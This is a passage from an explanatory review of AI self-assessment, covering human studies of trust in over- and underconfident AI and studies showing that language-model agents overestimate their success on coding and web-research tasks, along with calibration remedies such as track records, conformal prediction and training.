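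Israelsen and colleagues say two features of their framework should help against unjustified confidence. One is the order of dependence among the factors, described earlier. The other is that the competence standard comes from outside, so the software can't lower it to make the truck seem more competent. They accept that both give only "limited protection", because most of the data still come from the machine's own version of the task.

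The six-leg example shows how limited the protection is. Before the first run, the outcome score is +0.47, solver quality is about 1, and model validity has no value because there is no log. The missing score is easy to overlook and doesn't count against the other two. The external standard, the dispatcher's fixed requirement of 62.5 percent, doesn't help either because the software compares it with an incorrect forecast of 74 percent.

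After several runs, model validity should fall, which would give the dispatcher a reason to distrust the outcome score. One factor can therefore reveal errors in another, but only once at least one of them uses evidence from outside the model.

Israelsen and colleagues concede in their list of limitations that an autonomous system can at best "only detect whatever it is designed to look for". A check on the gang's speed won't reveal that someone at the depot is telling the gang which route the truck will take. Comparing forecast deliveries with actual ones would show that something was wrong, whatever the cause, but it would take many runs and wouldn't identify the informer. Designers need both narrow checks, which can be fast, and broad ones, which can detect problems whose causes nobody anticipated.

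### Whether people notice

A wrong report would do less harm if people noticed that it was wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this in two online experiments with 126 people each. Participants guessed whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70 percent of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60, 70 or 80 percent, depending on the group.

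In the first experiment, participants practised on ten photographs without learning the correct answers. Afterwards, only 29 percent of those with the underconfident AI and 26 percent of those with the overconfident AI recognized that its confidence was inaccurate. Most thought the confidence was about right, and their trust in the AI did not differ significantly from that of the group with accurate confidence.

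In the second experiment, unlike the first, participants read before practising whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and learned after each practice photograph whether their final choice had been right. This time, about three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI recognized the problem. The table shows what participants in both experiments did on the next 30 photographs, when they received no feedback.

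| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, no disclosure | Advice adopted, with disclosure | Accuracy gained, no disclosure | Accuracy gained, with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

The disclosure did not significantly improve accuracy in any group. People with the overconfident AI had been following too much bad advice, and after the disclosure they instead rejected too much good advice. They followed less of the good advice than people with the well-calibrated AI did, although both AIs were right equally often.

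Li and colleagues suggest that people may react to overconfidence in a machine as they would to arrogance in a colleague, and so lose trust in its answers as well as in the confidence it reports. The wording of the disclosure may also have contributed, because its example was an AI that claims 90 percent confidence and is right 70 percent of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10 points.

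Few participants could have detected a ten-point gap from practice alone, because an AI that is right 80 percent of the time will get seven or fewer right in about a third of sets of ten. So most of the improvement in recognition probably came from the disclosure rather than the feedback, though the experiment can't separate the two effects.

### Learning to correct a wrong report

People judge an AI's answers better with more feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. Participants had to judge whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. They learned the result after each of 50 trials.

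| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people had fully compensated for confidence that was too high or too low. Reversed confidence was much harder to adjust to, and 44 percent of that group still judged at most 60 percent of the later trials correctly.

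Li and Steyvers model how a person turns a reported confidence c into a belief v about the AI's chance of being right:

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here b is the person's baseline trust and w is how strongly they respond to changes in confidence. After each trial, both values shift in proportion to the difference between the result and what the person expected. The average starting values were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. Someone with those values would read the truck's forecast of 74 percent as 79 percent, even further from the correct figure of 26 percent. To read it as 26 percent with the same w, they would need b to fall to about −1.7.

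The experiment made learning easy because correct and wrong answers had very different confidence levels. An ideal observer could have judged 97 percent of trials correctly. People with the overconfident AI mainly had to learn to expect a correct answer only when its confidence was above 75 percent, instead of above 50. A dispatcher could make the same kind of adjustment for a truck whose reports are always too high but still rank maps correctly. If the reports are too high only on maps with bridges, a single adjustment won't work. Dispatchers also rarely see 50 results in nine minutes, the median length of the experiment.

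A wrong report can also affect how operators see themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's displayed confidence, and that the shift could persist after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback on whether decisions were correct reduced the shift.

### When an accurate number is not enough

Correcting the displayed confidence may not change what people do. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) asked 150 people how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity after seeing a rain forecast, and ran a similar test with loan decisions. Calibration alone did not bring people's decisions closer to the forecasts. The original forecasts were off by about nine percentage points on average, so there was limited room for improvement.

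Decisions followed the forecasts significantly more closely when the researchers also adjusted the calibrated numbers for how people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, people treat a stated 90 percent as if it were about 80, so the software displayed about 90 percent when the true figure was 80. Reported trust was the same with every method.

Nizri and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which an AI that displayed more confidence than was warranted improved people's final accuracy. That result is plausible when people would otherwise ignore good advice. Overstated confidence would do harm on the six-leg route, where the dispatcher already has too much reason to approve. It also makes the system's forecasts harder to check, because engineers have to keep the real forecast separately to compare it with results. Li and colleagues add that a company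 could use such adjustments to steer users towards choices that harm them.

### Remedies

Testing the truck against something other than its own model addresses the cause directly. On a closed track, riders could play the gang. The truck would lose no doughnuts when captured, so the testers could continue after each capture and drive 21 legs in less than four trips over the route. The riders would have to ride like the real gang. If the testers took the gang's speed from the designers' notes, the test would repeat the designers' mistake. Testers should also use roads that the planner usually avoids, and repeat the test as the truck wears.

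A track record from real deliveries doesn't depend on assumptions about the gang. Suppose the truck delivers in two of its first six runs, and the software combines this with its 74 percent forecast using the beta-binomial update described earlier. If the forecast counts as much as ten real runs, the new estimate is 58 percent and the dispatcher should cancel. If it counts as much as 100, the estimate is still 71 percent, and it would take about 30 runs at the true success rate to bring it below the dispatcher's limit. Designers who put too much weight on the simulator can delay the correction by that many runs.

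People are also likely to pay attention to a track record. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites Rechkemmer and Yin's finding that an AI's observed accuracy had more influence than its stated confidence on whether people accepted its answers. The dispatcher's screen could show both, for example "forecast 74 percent, delivered 2 of 6".

Before there is a record, the software could report a wider range. If the engineers think the truck's chance per leg could be anywhere from 80 to 95 percent, the chance of delivery is between 26 and 74 percent. The dispatcher can't decide from the range alone, because the limit of 62.5 percent lies inside it. If the true figure per leg must be either 80 or 95 percent, the dispatcher should approve the run only when 95 percent is at least 77 percent likely. That probability has to come from outside the truck's model, and the range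 may still be too narrow to include the true chance.

Widening every range by the same amount would also discourage good runs. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes earlier research in which hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's advice, but no more accurate. Widening a range helps only where the evidence is weaker, such as on a road network that no truck has driven.

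The last option is to withhold the report. Li and colleagues consider this for AI whose confidence is known to be miscalibrated, but object that users would lose the benefits of seeing uncertainty. Their experiments didn't test this, because no group received the AI's answers without its confidence. For a dispatcher, the benefit of withholding depends on what they would do without a report. On the six-leg route, withholding the forecast saves 14.5 points a run if the dispatcher then cancels, but nothing if they approve out of habit. An empty space on the screen might look like a sign that all is well, so the software should state that it has no reliable assessment.

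A compromise is to report the forecast with the assumption it depends on most: "74 percent if the gang rides no faster than 60 kilometres an hour; no runs on this network yet." A dispatcher who has heard about the new motorcycles would then know to cancel. Designers can do this only for assumptions they know are doubtful.

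## Self-reported competence in language-model agents

Designers can attach a warning to a truck's forecast because they wrote the truck's model and can name some of its assumptions. They have no such list of assumptions for a language-model agent, which is a language model that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps. If a bakery asks an agent to repair its ordering software, the agent reads and edits the code and runs commands, but nobody has written down the task's states, transition probabilities or rewards.

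The bakery can still set a competence standard, for example that the repaired software must pass certain tests. But it has none of what the truck's software used to predict whether a run would meet the standard. The simplest substitute, used in much of the research, is to ask the agent for a probability of success.

The studies of these agents do not use the five factors, so the counterparts in the table are an extrapolation from the framework.

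| Factor | Counterpart for a language-model agent | What researchers have tried |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | A stated chance of success, or the success rate over repeated attempts | Both |
| Solver quality | The agent's success rate compared with a stronger model's | The comparison, but not a score that predicts it for a new task |
| Model validity | A warning that a task is unlike those used for calibration | Tests on harder or unusual tasks, but not the warning |
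| Alignment with user intent | Detecting instructions with several reasonable readings | Robot planners that ask for help |
| Past experience | Results of earlier tasks, shown to the agent or used to train it | Both |

### Asking for a probability

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks and separately attempt them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most gave higher estimates on average to the tasks they could solve. Newer and larger models were not generally better at distinguishing these tasks from the ones they couldn't solve, although the Claude models improved. The researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its forecast.

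*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, with the much larger GLM-5.2 on longer command-line tasks, such as configuring systems and repairing code. Each model read a task description and gave five estimates, which the researchers averaged and compared with its success rate over repeated attempts.

| Model | Success, TBLite (100 tasks) | Overestimate | Success, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 harder tasks) | Overestimate |
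|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

Adding the columns gives forecasts on TBLite of about 80 percent for Qwen3.5-9B and about 77 percent for Tmax-9B. Anyone choosing between these two small models by their forecasts would have picked the worse one. Even GLM-5.2, the least overconfident model, had a Brier score of 0.21 on TBLite, slightly worse than the score of about 0.20 it would have had by reporting 73 percent for every task.

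### What a 55-point gap costs

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gaps. The study tested three models on 100 software repairs from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 100 lines across four files. One copy of a model did the repair. Another copy, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance that the repair would work, once beforehand and again after seeing the finished patch (the proposed change to the code).

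| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Suppose the bakery gains one point from a repair that works, loses one from a repair that fails, and gets nothing if it doesn't use the agent. If a repair succeeds with probability p, delegating it gains 2p − 1 points on average. Gemini's estimate of 77 percent implies an average gain of 0.54 points per repair, but the true success rate of 22 percent gives an average loss of 0.56. The 77 percent estimate comes from reviewing finished patches, so it applies to the decision to accept a patch. A bakery deciding whether to start a repair would see an estimate of 99 percent, which implies an average gain of 0.98 points.

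Every Brier score in the study was worse than the score the model would have got by always reporting its own average success rate. Gemini scored 0.65 on the finished patches, and reporting 22 percent every time would have scored 0.17. But the bakery can't know the average without a record of past repairs.

The estimates were also poor at separating successful repairs from failed ones. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.53 to 0.64 for estimates made before the repair and 0.51 to 0.58 for those made afterwards. All three models did slightly better before seeing the patch, although the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch draws attention away from how hard the task is. In one repair, the early estimate was 45 percent because the right setting was hard to find without outside documentation. The estimate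 rose to 82 percent once there was a neat patch to read, but the patch failed.

### Looking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried asking the reviewing copy to find bugs before giving its estimate. This produced the best calibration of the prompts they tried, but the estimates were still 20 to 40 points too high, and each task cost about $0.52 instead of $0.23.

For GPT, the new instructions lowered estimates by 11 points on repairs that worked and 12 on repairs that didn't. A standard statistical correction of the original estimates had a much lower average calibration error, 1 point compared with 30. But such a correction can't improve discrimination, so the bakery would learn from the corrected estimates how often GPT succeeds, and very little about this repair.

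Searching for bugs lowered Gemini's and Claude's estimates more for failed repairs than for successful ones, as a useful review should. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for failed repairs and 5 for successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. In one case, the estimated chance that a one-line fix would work was 85 percent in an ordinary review. It was 25 percent in the search for bugs, which revealed that a later step would drop the new data, and the fix did fail. With only 100 tasks, however, neither model's difference was statistically significant.

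### Estimates during the run

An agent can also give estimates while it works, as the truck's software does when it reassesses a run. Kaddour and colleagues showed the second copy the unfinished work at three points. Claude's average estimate fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three quarters, ten points below its true success rate. The estimates fell about as much on repairs that went on to work, so stopping runs with low estimates would also have stopped some that would have succeeded.

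Barkan and colleagues saw the opposite trend on 499 repairs from SWE-bench Verified, where each of ten models rated its own chances after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering were no better than the others. The studies may disagree because Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while the other study asked a copy to look for signs of confusion in another agent's work, but the models and tasks also differed.

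In web research, an agent's confidence predicts success better at the end of a task than halfway through. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had five models answer difficult questions with a search tool and state their confidence at every step. Halfway through, average confidence was 77 percent, while the success rate was 31 percent. The area under the ROC curve was 0.60 at that point and 0.85 at the end.

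They attribute much of this to agents changing direction. On one set of questions, 87 percent of runs contained at least one such change, and the average was 8.5 per run. An estimate made halfway through a run often describes a line of search that the agent is about to abandon. Commands that create or edit files are harder to abandon, and the halfway figure was higher on command-line tasks, at 0.66 to 0.78.

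The final estimates in web research were far more informative than the ones Kaddour and colleagues got from finished patches. This is probably because a research agent has already seen whether the pages it found fit the clues in the question, while the reviewers had to judge a patch they couldn't test. On the command-line tasks, where agents saw the results of their own commands, the final figure was 0.79 to 0.87.

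Li, Yu and colleagues compared two methods that used similar numbers of steps. One paused the agent to reflect whenever its confidence dropped below 80 percent. The other let the agent finish and, if its final confidence was below 90 percent, restarted it and told it that its last answer was probably wrong. Restarting gave more correct answers on all three sets of questions, which favours checking confidence at the end of a run over interrupting it.

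### Running the task many times

Repeated attempts are the closest equivalent to the truck's simulated runs. Engineers can copy the starting files and settings, let the agent try the task in each copy, and count the successes. Suvarna and colleagues ran 32 attempts per task. On one task, GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none, although both had forecast an 88 percent chance of success. The odds-based version of the outcome score would be +0.63 for GLM-5.2 and −1 for Qwen3.5-9B.

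Forecasting an agent's success from rehearsals works in a benchmark because a program grades every attempt. A business with such a program would rarely need the forecast, since it could let the agent keep trying until an attempt passed. Rehearsals are more useful when the final run is hard to undo. For example, an agent could practise updating a copy of a customer database before being allowed to change the real one.

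Without a grader, letting the agent judge its own attempts is risky. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B judged 31 of its own 32 attempts successful when only one was. This would put the estimated success rate at 97 percent instead of 3, and more attempts would not correct the error. A truck has the same problem when its simulator makes the gang too slow.

Software can also check how often the attempts agree, without a judge. Li, Yu and colleagues ran each question eight times and tried ten measures of agreement. The better ones separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the agent's final stated confidence, and one did better on a set of expert exam questions. But they require eight runs per question and can't detect a mistake that appears in every attempt.

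### Comparison with a stronger model

A stronger model could serve as the trusted solver. If GLM-5.2 succeeds 26 times out of 32 and Qwen3.5-9B never does, the bakery should switch models. If both always fail, it should give the job to a person. A surrogate that predicts the stronger model's success rate from the task description would avoid having to run that model on each new task, but Suvarna and colleagues did not build one.

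GLM-5.2's lead over Tmax-9B on TBLite depends on how many attempts each model gets. It was 18 points with one attempt each and 8 points with 32 attempts each, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

Solver quality also depends on the harness, the software that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 43 percent of TBLite tasks with one harness and 25 percent with another. GLM-5.2 ranged from 73 to 84 percent across harnesses, and did best with the one on which Tmax-9B did worst. A solver-quality score would therefore have to describe a model and its harness together.

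A cheaper option is to use the stronger model as a reviewer. Suvarna and colleagues gave each model the same 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and had it pick the one most likely to have succeeded.

| Who picks the attempt | Success of the chosen attempt, TBLite |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65% |
| A perfect judge | 85% |

The stronger reviewer helped, but a third of its choices still failed. Agreement between models does not guarantee accuracy either. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to estimate, before each repair, whether it would succeed. The models agreed on 87 percent of tasks, but only 13 percent of these shared predictions were correct.

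### Unfamiliar tasks

The truck's software can compare its transition probabilities with a log. A language model's expectations about what a command will do are spread through its parameters, so there is no table to compare with a log. Researchers can still test whether the model's confidence drops when a task is harder or stranger than usual.

The models in *Blind Spots* lowered their forecasts on the harder benchmark, but by two to three points less than their success rates fell. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to identify, from the writing, which answer came from a teenager. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was correct or tended to be higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed a lot between models, so a user who saw a high number would mostly learn which model had produced it. This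 was one narrow task, and the result may not hold elsewhere. The research agents' final estimates, for example, were informative.

The surprise index could be adapted for language-model agents, though this is untested. The agent could predict what each command will return before running it, and a separate program could count how often the result was one the agent had considered unlikely. A run of surprises would suggest that the agent has misunderstood the system. This would catch mistakes about how the bakery's software behaves, but not about what the bakery wants.

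### Robots that ask for help

The best-developed work on unclear instructions comes from robots that use a language model as their planner. Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask for Help*, applied conformal prediction to such planners. Instead of an interval for a run's total reward, the method here produces a shortlist of next steps. A simple version works like this:

1. Engineers collect example instructions. For each one, the planner gives a probability to several possible next steps, and a person marks the right step.
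2. The software records how far the right step's probability fell short of 100 percent, and picks a cut-off from these shortfalls by the same ranking rule as before.
3. For a new instruction, it keeps every step whose shortfall is no larger than the cut-off.
4. If one step is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks a person to choose.

If the cut-off is 75 points, the software keeps every step with a probability of at least 25 percent. Suppose someone tells the robot to put the doughnuts on the table, and there are two tables. The planner gives 50 percent to one table, 45 percent to the other and 5 percent to the floor. Both tables pass, so the robot asks which one.

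With an acceptable error rate of 10 percent, the software keeps the right step among its options for at least 90 percent of new instructions. An overconfident planner gives some right steps very low probabilities, which raises the cut-off, so the software keeps more steps and the bakery's robot asks more questions rather than making more mistakes.

As before, the guarantee is only an average. If the robot asks about 60 percent of instructions, all the errors could fall on the other 40 percent, and the robot could be wrong up to a quarter of the time when it acts without asking. The guarantee also covers only the choice of step, so the robot may choose the right table and drop the doughnuts on the way. Finally, as *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) points out, the guarantee assumes exchangeability, so a planner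 calibrated in a tidy kitchen has no guarantee in a busy one.

Later work tries to reduce the number of questions or to widen the range of uses. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planner so that fewer candidate steps pass the threshold, and it needed less help than the methods it was compared with. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) uses conformal prediction when translating instructions into temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and in what order.

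Vision-language-action models are harder to fit into this scheme because they turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, with no written list of steps. The probability of a movement is also a poor guide to the chance of success. If ten ways of gripping a box would all work, a model might give each of them a probability of 10 percent and appear very unsure about an easy task. One way around this is to describe the choices in words. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), the software samples several possible actions, predicts what each would lead to and describes the results. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, then rates the descriptions, and the software uses conformal prediction to choose which actions to keep. Like any simulator, the prediction step can be wrong.

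Vague instructions affect people's judgement as well. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared developers' estimates of how often model-written code was correct with the actual rate. Developers with loosely written requirements overestimated correctness by 23 points, while those with a complete list of constraints underestimated it by 22. The full list made people more cautious but hardly more accurate. That is still an improvement for a bakery that loses more from a broken ordering system than from an extra hour of checking.

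### Learning from results

An agent's instructions can include its track record. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a correct solution and costing $1 for a wrong one. The model could decline a contract and could see the results of the ones it had taken. Half the tasks were solvable, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. The researchers ran 512 such sequences.

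Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, which raised its profits, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of those offered. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. The models that improved did so mainly by declining more contracts, not by getting better at telling which ones they could do. All the models stayed overconfident. Their decisions were roughly consistent with their own estimates and with a dislike of risk, so better estimates should lead to better decisions. The instructions told the models that a failed contract was a sign of overconfidence, so the improvement may partly reflect this advice.

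Chatbots can remain overconfident even after clear failures. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which Trent Cash and colleagues asked people and chatbots to estimate their scores before and after several tasks. People usually lowered their estimates afterwards. In a picture-guessing game with 20 drawings, Gemini predicted about 10 correct answers, got fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had got more than 14.

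Software can keep the record instead. If a stated 77 percent counts as ten runs and the log holds 22 successes in 100 repairs, the beta-binomial update described earlier gives 27 percent. That estimate would have kept the bakery from accepting Gemini's patches. But the update treats every repair the same unless the bakery has enough records to keep separate logs for different kinds of work.

Developers can also train an agent on its results. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) also rewarded accurate confidence, because reward-based training is a suspected cause of overconfidence. The agent, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, played ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and succeeded in about 20 percent of attempts. It stated its confidence at every step, and after each attempt the training scored all these statements against the final result with the Brier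 score.

Before training, an agent's step count predicted success better than its stated confidence did. Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty, and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.75 for step count and 0.65 for stated confidence. Failed attempts tend to be longer, so a high step count is a bad sign. Step count has almost no predictive value in the first three steps, when a warning would be most useful, but any confidence signal for a long task should have to outperform it.

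After training, the average calibration error fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12. Much of the drop came from the agents learning that success is rare. Only about 6 percent of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and an agent that always reported that figure would have had a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents scored 0.044 to 0.054.

Training also improved discrimination. In the first three steps, the area under the ROC curve rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79 when comparing steps from all tasks. From its first step, the agent was better at recognizing which tasks it would fail, but it did not get better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In another game, TextWorld, this second ability seemed to improve early in the run, but the trained agent still scored only 0.51, about the same as guessing. Training did not reduce the agent's success rate in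 ALFWorld. Each version came from a single training run, so the exact gains are uncertain.

Recognizing hopeless tasks is the more valuable skill for the bakery, because it has to decide before the work starts whether to use the agent.

### Who reads the number

People may read too much into a confident answer. Danny Oppenheimer, one of Cash's co-authors, points out that a person who is unsure may frown or answer slowly, and that chatbots give fewer such cues. Cash suggests asking a chatbot how confident it is and treating low confidence as a good reason to distrust the answer.

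The web research results support treating low and high confidence differently, because only low confidence was a reliable signal. When an agent finished with a confidence below 80 percent, its answer was wrong about 95 percent of the time. But flagging these answers caught only 46 percent of the wrong ones. Since 62 percent of all answers were wrong, roughly half of the answers with confidence of 80 percent or more were wrong too.

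*Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) studies systems in which each agent does part of a job, then passes its answer and a confidence score to the next agent. That agent uses the score automatically, so an inflated score can bias every later step with no person there to question it.

Letting agents discuss an answer doesn't necessarily make their stated confidence more accurate. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), confidence rose during discussion by about 5.5 points when the final answer was right and 10.5 points when it was wrong, and the groups that got it wrong finished at nearly 90 percent confidence.
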